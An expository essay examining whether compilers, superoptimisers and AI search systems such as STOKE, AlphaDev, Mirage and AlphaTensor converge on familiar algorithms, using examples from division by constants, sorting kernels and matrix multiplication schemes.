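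Even on one kind of processor, more than one constant can work for a given divisor. In *The "magic div" algorithm*, a message to developers of the Free Pascal compiler, Moreton (2021) gives the usual code for division by 3 and a faster version for 64-bit processors. The faster version multiplies by 0x5555555555555556 and takes the upper 64 bits of the product, with no shift.

### Optimisations that spread code out

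Other optimisations give one piece of source code several different forms. Inlining replaces a call to a routine with a copy of the routine. In Godbolt's *Inlining*, the routine `change_case` converts a character to upper or lower case, depending on a setting. Another routine, `make_upper`, always calls it with the upper-case setting. Once the compiler has copied `change_case` into `make_upper`, it can delete the lower-case half of the copy. A caller that always used the lower-case setting would get a copy without the upper-case half. Someone reading the binary might find both copies and have little reason to think they came from the same routine.

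Compilers decide whether to inline a function by roughly estimating how much larger the code would become and how much faster it would likely run, and their estimates differ. Small edits to the source can change the decision. Godbolt mentions that adding a single line break once slowed Linux significantly because of how GCC estimated a function's size.

Loop unrolling writes out the passes of a loop one after another. In *Unrolling loops*, Godbolt (2025) compiles a loop that adds up a list of numbers, changing only the list's length between versions. When the compiler doesn't know the length, it produces an ordinary loop of four instructions. For a list of exactly eight numbers, it writes out all eight additions and drops the instructions that count passes and jump back. For 32 numbers, the unrolled code uses so many registers that it has to save some of their contents to memory temporarily.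 For 50, the compiler goes back to an ordinary loop.

Vectorisation uses instructions that operate on several numbers at once. To add up a long list four numbers at a time, the program keeps four running totals and combines them at the end, with extra code for any numbers left over. The source has only one total, so an analyst will not find a one-to-one match with source variables.

Compilers also reorder instructions. In Godbolt's decimal conversion, the compiled loop moves to the next position in memory before it calculates the digit for the current one. Near the end of the loop, it stores that digit one position back. The instructions for the division and the remainder come between these two steps, which belong together in the source.

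### One function, two compilers

GCC and Clang can produce different algorithms from the same few lines. In *When compilers surprise you* (2025), Godbolt gives both a function that uses a loop to add up all the whole numbers below v. GCC keeps the loop but handles two numbers on each pass, using the fact that x + (x + 1) = 2x + 1. At the higher optimisation level -O3, it vectorises the loop. Clang removes the loop altogether and calculates

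v + (v − 1)(v − 2)/2 − 1

For v = 5, the formula gives 5 + 6 − 1 = 10, the sum of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. It simplifies to v(v − 1)/2, which many people learn at school. When v is a million, GCC's loop at the lower level makes about half a million passes, while Clang's version still takes a few instructions.

Both compilers are mature and were optimising for speed, yet they did not converge. Both results are familiar structures, but Clang's was hard to recognise. Godbolt, who has worked with compilers for more than twenty years, had to work through the algebra before he saw what the code was doing. He suspects its odd shape comes partly from avoiding overflow and partly from how Clang tracks loop variables. The algebra fits his second guess. With n = v − 1, the formula is n + n(n − 1)/2, a natural way to write a total whose increments grow by one on each pass.

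### Where the agreement comes from

When compilers agree, they may simply be using the same rule. Division by 7 needs the constant (2³⁵ + 3)/7, which is 33 bits long, so it doesn't fit in a 32-bit register. About 23 per cent of the divisors that Mitsunari and Hoshino (2026) checked in *Optimization of 32-bit Unsigned Division by Constants on 64-bit Targets* have this problem. In March 2026, GCC, Clang, Microsoft's compiler and Apple's version of Clang all multiplied by the lower 32 bits of the constant and made up for the missing bit with a subtraction, an addition and extra shifts.

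A processor with 64-bit registers does not need these extra steps. If the compiler shifts the constant 29 places to the left in advance, a single multiplication leaves the quotient in the upper 64 bits of the product. In a benchmark of repeated divisions by 7, 19 and 107, Mitsunari and Hoshino's version ran 1.67 times as fast on an Intel Xeon and 1.98 times as fast on an Apple M4. LLVM has adopted the change, and a patch for GCC was under review when they published.

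The four compilers had therefore produced the same code, even though it was far from the fastest available. They did so because they all used the method that Granlund and Montgomery published in 1994 and built into GCC. The source code of another compiler, Go (2016), cites their paper.

Counting the compilers that agree can also overstate the number of independent trials. *Advent of Compiler Optimisations*, a post on a Fortran forum, reports that gfortran, flang and ifx all produce the same code for a function that adds two numbers. But flang and ifx both use LLVM to generate code, so these are closer to two trials than three.

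Efficiency still explains part of the agreement between compilers. People wrote the division rule because division is slow, and a search for the fewest instructions would also reduce Godbolt's four addition routines to one instruction, since there is no shorter way to add two arbitrary numbers. But compilers can apply only the rewrites that their developers have written, and those developers read the same papers. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about optimisation in general. Programs that search for efficient code without a fixed list of rewrites provide a better test.

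## What superoptimisers find when they search for the cheapest code

A superoptimiser takes a function, searches through programs that might compute it, and keeps the correct one that scores best on a measure such as length or speed. It doesn't work from a list of improvements. Its developers choose the instructions, the measure and the search method, but they don't have to know in advance what a good program looks like.

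### Trying every short program

In *Superoptimizer* (1987), Massalin describes the program that gave the method its name. It takes machine code that defines a function, then generates every sequence of one instruction from a chosen list, every sequence of two, and so on, until one computes the same function. Because it has already rejected every shorter sequence, the one it finds is the shortest those instructions allow.

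The number of candidates grows exponentially with program length, so each check has to be fast. Massalin's first version derived a logical formula for each program's output and compared the formulas. It tested about 40 programs a second, which limited it to programs of three instructions. The later version ran each candidate on a few inputs instead. For a function that returns the sign of a number, the first three inputs were −1000, 0 and 456. Programs that always give the same answer fail on these, and so do programs that return their input unchanged. Programs that passed then had to give the correct answer for every integer from −1024 to 1024. With this test, the superoptimiser checked 50,000 programs a second and could find programs of 12 instructions in several hours on a computer of the time.

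A program can pass such tests and still be wrong, so Massalin also checked the results by hand and had not yet found an incorrect one. The programs were only 4 to 13 instructions long, so one person could work out what they did without difficulty, however strange they looked.

### The sign function in three instructions

The sign function returns 1 for a positive number, 0 for zero and −1 for a negative number. Most programmers would write it with comparisons and jumps. On the Motorola 68020, the main processor in Massalin's experiments, this typically takes eight instructions. Clever programmers can do it in six, and the superoptimiser needed four. On the Intel 8086, three are enough:

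```
cwd
neg ax
adc dx, dx
```

The input is in register ax, and the answer ends up in dx. The instruction `cwd` fills dx with copies of the input's sign bit, which makes dx −1 if the input is negative and 0 otherwise. Next, `neg ax` subtracts the input from zero. This requires a borrow if the input is nonzero, so the processor sets a bit called the carry flag to 1 in that case and to 0 otherwise. Finally, `adc dx, dx` adds dx to itself and then adds the carry flag.

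| Input | dx after `cwd` | Carry after `neg` | dx after `adc` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |
| −7 | −1 | 1 | −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 |

Massalin writes that many of the superoptimiser's programs bear "little resemblance to the source programs". This program has no comparisons or jumps. It also negates the input only for the effect on the carry flag, and never uses the result.

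The program is still interpretable. If [x < 0] stands for 1 when x is negative and 0 otherwise, and [x ≠ 0] works the same way, it computes

sign(x) = [x ≠ 0] − 2[x < 0]

The four-instruction program for the 68020 looks different but follows the same formula. It moves the sign bit into the carry flag, turns it into −1 or 0, negates the input to set the carry again, then doubles the −1 or 0 and adds the carry. The shortest programs for two different processors therefore share a computational structure, though most programmers would have used a different one.

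Some short sequences kept coming back in the results. To find the smaller of two unsigned numbers X and Y, the superoptimiser produced four instructions that compute

Y + ((X − Y) AND m)

where m is all ones in binary if X is smaller than Y and all zeros otherwise. AND keeps only the digits that are 1 on both sides, so it leaves X − Y alone in one case and wipes it out in the other. For X = 3 and Y = 8, this gives 8 − 5 = 3. For X = 8 and Y = 3, it gives 3 + 0 = 3. A similar sequence turned up in the program for the larger of two numbers, and the trick for extracting a sign turned up in both the sign function and the absolute value. Massalin hoped to compile a list of such idioms, which people could then string together into programs close to the shortest.

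For division, Massalin had hoped for a clever shortcut, but the superoptimiser found only programs that multiply by the reciprocal, an approach for which Granlund and Montgomery later proved a general rule. To divide a number from 0 to 99 by 10, it found seven instructions that shift and add to multiply by roughly 13/128. This is slightly more than a tenth, but the program rounds down at each shift, so 89 correctly gives 8 and 90 gives 9. Massalin counted this as a negative result, but it supports the familiarity claim because an exhaustive search with no rule for division arrived at a method that people also use.

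### Random search with a cost function

Exhaustive search becomes too slow at about a dozen instructions. STOKE, a superoptimiser for 64-bit x86 processors, gives up the guarantee of finding the best program and makes random changes instead. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2013), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, give each candidate R a cost relative to the original program T:

c(R; T) = eq(R; T) + perf(R; T)

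The term eq measures how wrong the candidate is. STOKE runs both programs on 32 test inputs and counts the binary digits in which their outputs differ, then adds penalties for errors such as reading memory that is off limits. Candidates get partial credit, so they can improve a few digits at a time. A correct value in the wrong register adds only a small penalty. The term perf estimates running time from the average time each instruction takes.

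At each step, STOKE replaces an instruction, changes part of one, or swaps two. It always keeps a change that lowers the cost. If a change raises the cost by Δ, STOKE keeps it with probability e^(−βΔ), where β is 0.1. It therefore keeps a rise of 10 about 37 per cent of the time, and a rise of 50 less than 1 per cent of the time. Keeping some worse programs lets the search move past programs that no small change can improve. Once a candidate passes all the tests, a theorem prover checks whether it matches the original on every input.

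STOKE's results depended heavily on where its search started. An early version started from unoptimised compiler output and consistently reached the equivalent of GCC's optimised code, but it rarely matched expert code. Schkufza and colleagues explain that compilers also make many small improvements in turn, so both processes end up with similar code. To reach a different algorithm, the search would have to build it alongside the old one, making the program slower and slower, and delete the old one only at the end. They therefore added a phase that starts from random instructions and looks for any correct program, however slow. A second phase then speeds up that program.

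The superoptimiser STOKE rewrote a Montgomery multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. The routine multiplies two 64-bit numbers, which gives a 128-bit product. The code produced by the compiler GCC splits the numbers into halves and combines four smaller products, much as one might work out 47 × 86 from 40 × 80, 40 × 6, 7 × 80 and 7 × 6. STOKE's code uses one instruction that produces the whole 128-bit product. It is 16 lines shorter than GCC's code, 1.6 times as fast, and slightly faster than the assembly code an expert wrote for the library.

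A program that multiplies once is also easier to recognise as multiplication than one that multiplies four times and adds the partial results, and in this case the more efficient program was probably the more familiar one too.

### Old tricks undone

Something similar happened with 25 small programs from Hacker's Delight, a book of bit tricks. One of them replaces a with b, b with c, and c with a. The book describes a series of conditional assignments as the natural way to write this, but gives a more convoluted formula for processors that would need slow jumps to carry out those assignments. Modern x86 processors have conditional moves, which copy a value only if a condition holds. GCC nevertheless translated the convoluted formula literally, while STOKE found the natural version, which takes five lines.

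STOKE again replaced four multiplications with one when computing the upper half of a 64-bit product. The results closest to being new use `popcnt`, an instruction that counts the ones in a number's binary form, to test whether the number is a power of 2 or has an odd number of ones. Even these stay close to the definitions of the properties they test, since a power of 2 is a number with exactly one 1 in binary. Schkufza and colleagues describe these results as typical of superoptimisers and don't claim them as discoveries.

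Massalin's superoptimiser made plain programs strange, but STOKE replaced some strange programs with plain ones. Much of this difference comes from the processors they targeted. If a processor has a single instruction for the job, the optimal program may simply use it. Otherwise, the program may exploit side effects of other instructions, such as changes to the carry flag.

STOKE could not build three of the 25 programs from scratch. One of them rounds a number up to the next power of 2, so the correct answer in binary always contains a single 1. A program that always returns zero gets only one digit wrong per test, so the cost function scores it as nearly perfect. The structures a search finds therefore depend partly on which intermediate programs earn partial credit, even when the finished programs have the same cost.

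STOKE also optimised a loop that doubles every number in a linked list, and it produced the same code as an earlier superoptimiser that enumerates short sequences of instructions. The convergence claim predicts this kind of agreement between methods. But both could optimise only the code inside the loop, so they left in instructions that copy a value to and from memory on every pass. GCC removed those instructions, and its code was faster.

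### Thousands of small finds

Souper, a superoptimiser that works inside a compiler, takes fragments of LLVM's intermediate representation and searches for more efficient equivalents, first with no new instructions, then with one, and so on. *A Synthesizing Superoptimizer* (Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues, 2017) reports that when Souper was used to build LLVM itself, it found about 7,900 distinct optimisations and applied them 85,000 times. LLVM could not perform many of these on its own, despite its long list of rewriting rules.

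Many of Souper's finds replace a computation with a constant rather than introduce a new idiom. For example, one function adds 3 to a number if its remainder when divided by 4 is 0, adds 2 if the remainder is 1, adds 1 if it is 2, and otherwise leaves the number alone. It then returns the new number's remainder when divided by 4, which is always 3, so Souper replaces the entire function with that constant. Sasnauskas and colleagues report that the Clang compiler became 4.4 per cent smaller in a build where Souper only replaced variables with constants.

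An analyst who reads "return 3" sees no unfamiliar code, but can't recover the four cases from it. Optimisations like this neither support nor undermine the familiarity claim, because they remove structure without replacing it.

### AlphaDev's missing instruction

Sorting libraries break long lists into short ones and sort the shortest pieces with small routines for a fixed number of items. Programmers often build these routines as sorting networks, which are fixed arrangements of compare-and-swap steps. Each step puts the smaller of two numbers first. Three steps are enough to sort three numbers, and on x86 each step takes four instructions: a copy, a comparison and two conditional moves.

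*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi et al., 2023) presented AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that learned from rewards to write sorting routines in assembly language. Its routine for three numbers has 17 instructions, one fewer than the human benchmark. Google DeepMind (2023) announced algorithms "surpassing those honed by scientists and engineers over decades". LLVM's developers added AlphaDev's routines to their standard C++ library.

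The improvement was small. Justine (2023) explained on a personal web page that the usual code for three numbers repeats a block of four instructions three times, and that AlphaDev showed one of the copies is unnecessary. Mankowitz and colleagues call this the swap move. An earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so the routine can find the smallest of A, B and C by comparing only A and B. The copy move, which they found in part of a routine for eight numbers, relies on similar reasoning. If D is at least as large as the smaller of A and C, it can't be the smallest of the three, and the routine can ignore it. Both moves correct a sorting network, and someone who knows sorting networks would still recognise the design.

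Mankowitz and colleagues also claimed to have proved by brute force that no program for sorting three numbers has fewer than 17 instructions. Neri (2023) replied with two shorter programs in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop. The other has 15 and makes all three possible comparisons, combines the results into a single number, and uses that number to look up in a small table where each input belongs, without swapping anything. So the shortest known program has a different structure when a few more kinds of instruction are allowed. Neri also wrote a straightforward C++ version that compiles to 18 instructions and ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's 17-instruction program in his benchmarks.

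### Counting the shortest programs

A search that stops at its first success doesn't show how many other programs work equally well. Ullrich and Hack (2024) counted the equally good programs for sorting routines in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*. They allowed only copies, comparisons and two kinds of conditional move, and left out the instructions that load the numbers from memory and store them again.

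For three numbers, the shortest correct programs have 11 instructions, and there are 5,602 of them. Adding six instructions for loading and storing gives 17, so AlphaDev's routine is as short as possible under these rules, though not under Neri's. A constraint solver, which searches quite differently, initially found 33,612 programs. After Ullrich and Hack removed symmetries and required the output to be in ascending order, the same 5,602 remained. The first count is exactly six times the second, and six is the number of ways to order three registers.

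| Numbers to sort | Shortest program | Standard sorting network | Shortest programs found | Distinct combinations of commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 instructions | 12 instructions | 5,602 (all of them) | 23 |
| 4 | 20 instructions | 20 instructions | 2,233,360 (possibly more exist) | 63 |

The search for four numbers took more than a week and skipped candidates that looked unpromising, so it may have missed some of the shortest programs. A separate two-week search, which skipped no candidate that could have succeeded, showed that 19 instructions are not enough.

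Most of the variety among the 5,602 programs for three numbers is superficial. Ullrich and Hack found only 23 combinations of commands among them, and conclude that many of the programs differ only in the order of their instructions and the names of their registers. The number of computational structures may not be exactly 23, because two programs could use the same commands in ways that no relabelling makes equivalent, but it is probably much closer to 23 than to 5,602. Two independent searches that picked from these programs at random would hardly ever agree on the exact code, but searches on this task might roughly converge on structures.

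The standard sorting network for four numbers is as short as any program that sorts them, so an optimiser that minimises length might well produce it. But over two million other programs are just as short, and minimising length does not favour the standard network over them. For three numbers, the standard network is one instruction longer than the shortest program, so a perfect optimiser could not produce it. It might still produce something similar. The example that Ullrich and Hack print starts with two ordinary compare-and-swaps and differs from the network only in its last three instructions.

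Measuring speed as well as length narrows the choice. On one benchmark, the 11-instruction programs took between 5.8 and 10.9 milliseconds. AlphaDev's took 6.7 and ranked 1,494th of more than 5,600 programs, behind a simple handwritten routine at 928th. But the fastest routine depended on the test. When Ullrich and Hack put the routines inside a mergesort, one of Neri's was slightly faster than all of theirs.

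### Attention on graphics processors

*Mirage* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) searches for fast ways to run neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs), which have a large, slow memory and much smaller, faster ones near the arithmetic units. It describes programs at three levels, from the whole GPU down to a single thread of instructions. The search can rearrange the algebra, change how the GPU divides up the work, and merge steps so that intermediate results stay in fast memory.

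One test of Mirage was attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different positions in a text. FlashAttention, which experts designed by hand, reorders and merges the steps of attention to avoid accessing slow memory. One implementation takes more than 700 lines of code. Mirage rediscovered FlashAttention and a related design called FlashDecoding, and also found programs that were up to 2.2 times as fast for a common form of attention.

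These faster programs are variations on known designs. FlashAttention divides the work partly by the positions that receive information, and FlashDecoding partly by the positions that supply it. Mirage searches over both options for each case, and also chooses the number of blocks. An expert who knew the two human designs would have little trouble recognising the result.

Mirage and the experts converged, but not independently. Wu and colleagues cite FlashAttention as an optimisation that earlier search methods could not express, and they built Mirage to express it. For another test, they added an operator by hand because Mirage otherwise could not express a common trick for merging two matrix multiplications, and Mirage then used that operator. The rediscovery of FlashAttention shows that the design is among the fastest Mirage can consider, but a search with different building blocks might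 have found a different one.

Another of Mirage's results would be harder to read. Many language models divide a list of numbers by a measure of its overall size, r, and then multiply the list by a table of weights W. With inputs xᵢ and scaling factors gᵢ, the k-th output is

Σᵢ (xᵢgᵢ / r) Wᵢₖ = (1/r) Σᵢ xᵢgᵢWᵢₖ

The division can therefore come after the multiplication. Mirage's program computes r alongside the sum on the right, then divides, which made it 1.9 times as fast as handwritten code on one GPU and 1.6 times as fast on another. The algebra is elementary, but an analyst looking for the usual normalisation step, which finishes before the multiplication begins, would not find it.

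### How odd code becomes familiar

Some tricks that superoptimisers find later become standard. The three-instruction sign function is now a stock example, and Cox uses it in *Superoptimizer* (2008) to introduce the subject to programmers. He also mentions that Torbjörn Granlund, co-author of the division rule, and Richard Kenner used a superoptimiser to eliminate jumps from GCC's output. Developers of LLVM and Microsoft's C++ compiler have written optimisations by hand after Souper found them.

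A single find usually has to become a general rule before it is worth adding to a compiler, and this can be hard. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, give this example, where ⊕ (exclusive or) produces a 1 wherever two binary digits differ:

((x ⊕ 173) AND 94) ⊕ 57 = (x AND 94) ⊕ 53

AND distributes over ⊕ as multiplication does over addition, so the left-hand side equals (x AND 94) ⊕ (173 AND 94) ⊕ 57. The last two terms combine to give 53, because 173 AND 94 is 12 and 12 ⊕ 57 is 53. The same simplification works for any three constants, but the four numbers look arbitrary until someone states the rule.

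People don't always find the general rule behind an optimisation. One LLVM maintainer wrote of another optimisation, "I don't know how to generalize this specific fold." Liao and colleagues had language models propose general rules, which separate software then checked for correctness and speed. The system generalised 90 of 102 optimisations. Of the 81 that an earlier, search-based tool could also attempt, the system generalised 74 and the earlier tool generalised 35. Some of the answers might have been in the models' training data, but 62 of the 102 optimisations came from problems reported after that data ended, and the system generalised 54 of those. It also produced a rule for the optimisation that the maintainer couldn't generalise, and an LLVM maintainer agreed that the rule was correct and general.

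GrowLibm, another system from March 2026, looks for mathematical expressions worth making into named library functions. In *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning*, Regehr, Briles and colleagues (2026) run a superoptimiser on scientific software and collect the expressions it considers during its search, rather than the programs it finally selects. They rank these expressions by how much the software would gain if an expert wrote a fast and accurate version of each. In a library for drawing maps, one such expression was log((1 + x)/(1 − x)), which appears in several map projections, sometimes with the fraction inverted. The expression wasn't entirely new, because an influential old mathematics library already computes it as a step in its logarithm function.

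A fair test of the familiarity claim compares superoptimised code with what people knew when the search ran. Comparing it with today's compilers and programming books would turn up many matches, but some would be there because a superoptimiser had supplied the trick. By the fair test, multiplying by a reciprocal and FlashAttention are much better evidence for the claim than the sign function is.

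Well-known finds are also unrepresentative. Liao and colleagues report that developers often abandon valid optimisations because generalising them takes too much work. So the tricks that reach a compiler or a textbook are mostly ones that somebody managed to explain, and they make superoptimised code seem more readable than it usually is. A fairer test would be to count how many of a random sample of Souper's 7,900 optimisations were instances of rules published before Souper found them.

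For an analyst, recognising a trick that was unknown in 1987 is now just as useful as recognising one that people invented. But if language models produce rules faster than anyone can learn them, a larger catalogue may not help a person reading code much without software to search it. Regehr and colleagues have built a prototype of such software for the functions GrowLibm proposes, and it found 26 places to use them in the compiled code of five map projections.

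## How many best algorithms there are for matrix multiplication

Ullrich and Hack's count of the shortest routines for sorting four numbers may be incomplete, but matrix multiplication allows a firmer count. For two-by-two matrices, mathematicians have proved that exactly one algorithm, up to symmetry, uses the fewest multiplications. For three-by-three matrices, researchers have found tens of thousands of algorithms that use the fewest multiplications known, and they are still finding more.

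A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply two 2×2 matrices A and B, the standard method combines the rows of A with the columns of B. For example, the top left entry of the product C is

c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁

where a₁₂ is the entry in row 1, column 2 of A. The four entries of C take eight multiplications and four additions.

### Why only multiplications count

The algorithms discussed here all have the same form. They multiply sums of entries of A by sums of entries of B, then add and subtract the resulting products to get the entries of C. The sums may include coefficients such as −1 or 2. An algorithm of this form is called a scheme, and the standard method is a scheme with eight products.

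Algorithms for matrix multiplication are usually compared by the number of multiplications they use, ignoring additions. This makes sense because the entries can themselves be matrices. For example, two 1,024×1,024 matrices can each be cut into quarters and treated as 2×2 matrices. Each multiplication in a 2×2 algorithm then multiplies two 512×512 matrices, which the same algorithm can split again. After ten rounds, only single numbers are left. The standard algorithm, which uses eight multiplications per round, needs 8¹⁰ in total, about 1.07 billion, while an algorithm that uses seven needs 7¹⁰, about 282 million. Extra additions matter less because adding two n×n matrices takes only n² steps.

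A scheme that multiplies k×k matrices with r products can multiply n×n matrices in a number of steps that grows like n to the power log_k r. This exponent is 3 for the standard method and about 2.807 for a 2×2 scheme with seven products. The scheme must never swap the two factors of a product, since AB and BA usually differ when A and B are matrices.

### Strassen's seven products

In 1968, Volker Strassen set out to prove that no algorithm uses fewer multiplications than the standard one. According to *The geometry of rank decompositions of matrix multiplication I* (2016), he expected this to be difficult, so he tried 2×2 matrices first. He found a scheme with seven products instead:

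| Products | Entries of C |
|---|---|
| m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ |
| m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ | c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅ |
| m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄ |
| m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆ |
| m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | |
| m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | |
| m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | |

To check c₁₁, one multiplies out the four products:

- m₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₂₂b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₂
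- m₄ = a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₁₁
- −m₅ = −a₁₁b₂₂ − a₁₂b₂₂
- m₇ = a₁₂b₂₁ + a₁₂b₂₂ − a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₂₂

Ten of the twelve terms cancel in pairs, leaving a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, the correct result. In 1971, Winograd and, separately, Hopcroft and Kerr proved that six products are not enough.

### One algorithm up to symmetry

Strassen's scheme has many disguises. If one swaps the two rows of A, the rows of C also swap, so one can exchange the row labels of A and C throughout the scheme and still get correct results. The first product then becomes (a₂₁ + a₁₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂). More generally, one can apply the scheme to altered matrices and undo the change afterwards, because

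(PAQ⁻¹)(QBR⁻¹) = P(AB)R⁻¹

for any invertible matrices P, Q and R. This can turn a scheme whose coefficients are all 0, 1 or −1 into one full of fractions.

The remaining symmetries are simpler. One can reorder the products, or double one factor of a product and halve the other. One can also reflect all the matrices across their diagonals, which reverses the order of multiplication. Each product also has three tables of coefficients, one for the entries of A, one for the entries of B, and one for its contributions to C. If the table for C is written with its rows and columns exchanged, the scheme stays correct when one swaps the three tables in a cycle.

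In 1978, Hans de Groote proved that these symmetries can turn Strassen's scheme into any other seven-product scheme for 2×2 matrices. Vladimir Burichenko notes in *On symmetries of the Strassen algorithm* (2014) that parts of de Groote's proof are vague, but he found an independent proof of the theorem.

Any optimiser that reduces the number of products to seven must therefore have found a version of Strassen's algorithm, whatever search method it uses. There are infinitely many versions, so an analyst who compares coefficients one by one could still fail to recognise the algorithm.

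### Tens of thousands of algorithms for 3×3 matrices

The standard method for multiplying 3×3 matrices uses 27 products, and Julian Laderman published a scheme with 23 in 1976. In *New ways to multiply 3 x 3-matrices* (2019), Heule, Kauers and Seidl looked for other 23-product schemes by writing the conditions for a correct scheme as 729 equations in 621 unknown coefficients. They first used a solver for logical formulas to solve these equations in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0 and every coefficient is 0 or 1. This was still very hard, so in some runs they copied about half of the coefficients from a known scheme. The solver often filled in the rest to give a truly different scheme.

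After about 35 years of computing time, the researchers had roughly 270,000 solutions, or about 13,000 when symmetric versions are counted once. They could nearly always restore the missing minus signs to get a scheme that works for ordinary numbers. They also found families of schemes with up to 17 adjustable parameters.

*So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (Perminov, 2026) reports that the existing collection contains 17,376 inequivalent schemes, and it presents a second collection of 62,029. Some of these may duplicate earlier ones, so the two collections together contain at least 78,634 inequivalent schemes.

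Perminov tells schemes apart by the rank of each coefficient table (its number of independent rows), which none of the symmetries changes. In Strassen's scheme, all three tables for m₁ have rank 2, while those for the other six products have rank 1. Two schemes can't be equivalent if their lists of ranks differ in more than order. No two of Perminov's schemes have the same list. The 17,376 inequivalent schemes from Heule and colleagues have only 387 different lists, so schemes with the same ranks can also be inequivalent.

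More than half of Perminov's schemes came from gradient descent combined with another numerical method. So gradient descent on one task, with a fixed number of products, can end at tens of thousands of different solutions. But Perminov kept only one scheme for each list of ranks, so the collection doesn't show how often separate runs reach the same scheme, and some schemes might be much easier to reach than others.

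*The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, 2026) proves that 23 products is the minimum in arithmetic modulo 2. The same minimum applies to schemes with whole-number coefficients, because replacing each coefficient with its remainder modulo 2 gives a valid scheme modulo 2. The 43,715 of Perminov's schemes that have only whole-number coefficients therefore use the fewest products possible for schemes of that kind. If coefficients such as ½ are allowed, the minimum could still be 21 or 22.

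*A New General-Purpose Method to Multiply 3x3 Matrices Using Only 23 Multiplications* (2011) took the unexpected number of solutions as a sign that 22 multiplications might be possible, but that guess was wrong for whole-number coefficients.

### What this does to the argument from few solutions

The argument that optimised programs converge because a task has few efficient solutions holds for 2×2 matrices but fails for 3×3, even though the task, the measure of efficiency and the form of the programs are the same. Because a small change in size makes this much difference, it seems unsafe to assume that a task has few efficient solutions when nobody has counted them.

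Every seven-product scheme for 2×2 matrices is equivalent to Strassen's, but a 23-product scheme for 3×3 matrices might be previously unknown. Heule and colleagues' software can decide in about a second whether two schemes are equivalent, so an analyst could check the 3×3 scheme against a catalogue, but may well find no match.

The schemes agree more when they are compared only by the ranks of their tables. Practically every scheme in Perminov's collection includes some products whose tables all have rank 1 and others whose tables all have rank 2. Perminov also found all 771 lists of ranks that occur in two earlier collections, without using those collections in the search. The schemes may therefore be variations on fewer patterns than their number suggests, though the products can't be identified from their ranks alone.

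Counting additions as well as products would also narrow the choice. Laderman's scheme originally used 98 additions, and later researchers reduced this to 62, but other 23-product schemes need only 55. An optimiser that counted both would therefore favour those schemes over Laderman's, even though his is the best known. All the 23-product schemes have an exponent of about 2.854, which is higher than Strassen's, so they need more operations than his on large matrices, and engineers have had little reason to adopt them.

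### AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

AlphaTensor, a Google DeepMind system from 2022, treated the search for schemes as a game. The game starts with a three-dimensional table showing which pairs of input entries each output needs. Each move chooses one product and subtracts its contribution from the table. The player loses one point per move and aims to reduce the table to zeros, so the highest-scoring games give the schemes with the fewest products.

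AlphaTensor started without any knowledge of existing algorithms and rediscovered Strassen's, according to Google DeepMind (2022). By de Groote's theorem, it could not have found an inequivalent scheme with seven products. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) also lists Laderman's algorithm among the rediscoveries. Finding a scheme with 23 products would not be enough to show that AlphaTensor had rediscovered Laderman's, because many inequivalent schemes use 23 products.

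Applying Strassen's scheme twice multiplies 4×4 matrices using 7 × 7 = 49 products. This was the only known kind of 49-product scheme until AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 inequivalent 49-product schemes that don't consist of Strassen's scheme applied twice. AlphaTensor also found a scheme with 47 products, but it works only for arithmetic modulo 2.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to guide an evolutionary search, found a scheme for matrices of complex numbers that uses 48 products, one fewer than the 49-product schemes, according to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. An optimiser that stopped at 49 products could have produced any of thousands of schemes, so optimisers can also fail to converge on a single scheme before they reach the minimum.

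Other researchers soon simplified AlphaEvolve's results. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gives a 48-product scheme that doesn't need complex numbers. It also converts AlphaEvolve's complex-valued scheme for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 one into an equivalent scheme with ordinary fractions, by multiplying some rows and columns by i, the square root of −1.

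*Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) presents a version of 4×4 matrix multiplication that uses 48 products and 204 additions, subtractions and scalings. This version works in any number system that contains ½. Its exponent is about 2.7925, slightly lower than Strassen's.

### Checking a scheme and explaining it

Anyone can check a scheme by multiplying it out, and a computer can do this for thousands of schemes. Heule and colleagues point out that constructing one is much less obvious. Every correct scheme returns the product of the two matrices, so a person can predict its output without understanding its computational structure. A better test of an explanation is whether it would let a person rebuild the scheme's products without memorising the coefficients.

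Strassen's scheme passes this test. The product m₂ uses a₂₁ + a₂₂ and b₁₁, and contributes m₂ to c₂₁ and −m₂ to c₂₂. With rows and columns exchanged for C, its three tables are

(21 + 22, 11, 12 − 22)

Moving the first table to the end gives (11, 12 − 22, 21 + 22), which is m₃, and repeating the move gives m₇. The same move takes m₄ to m₆ and then to m₅, and leaves m₁ unchanged. Three products and one rule are enough to recover all seven. *Strassen's 2x2 matrix multiplication algorithm* (2017) proves that the scheme is correct without writing out any matrices or checking that terms cancel.

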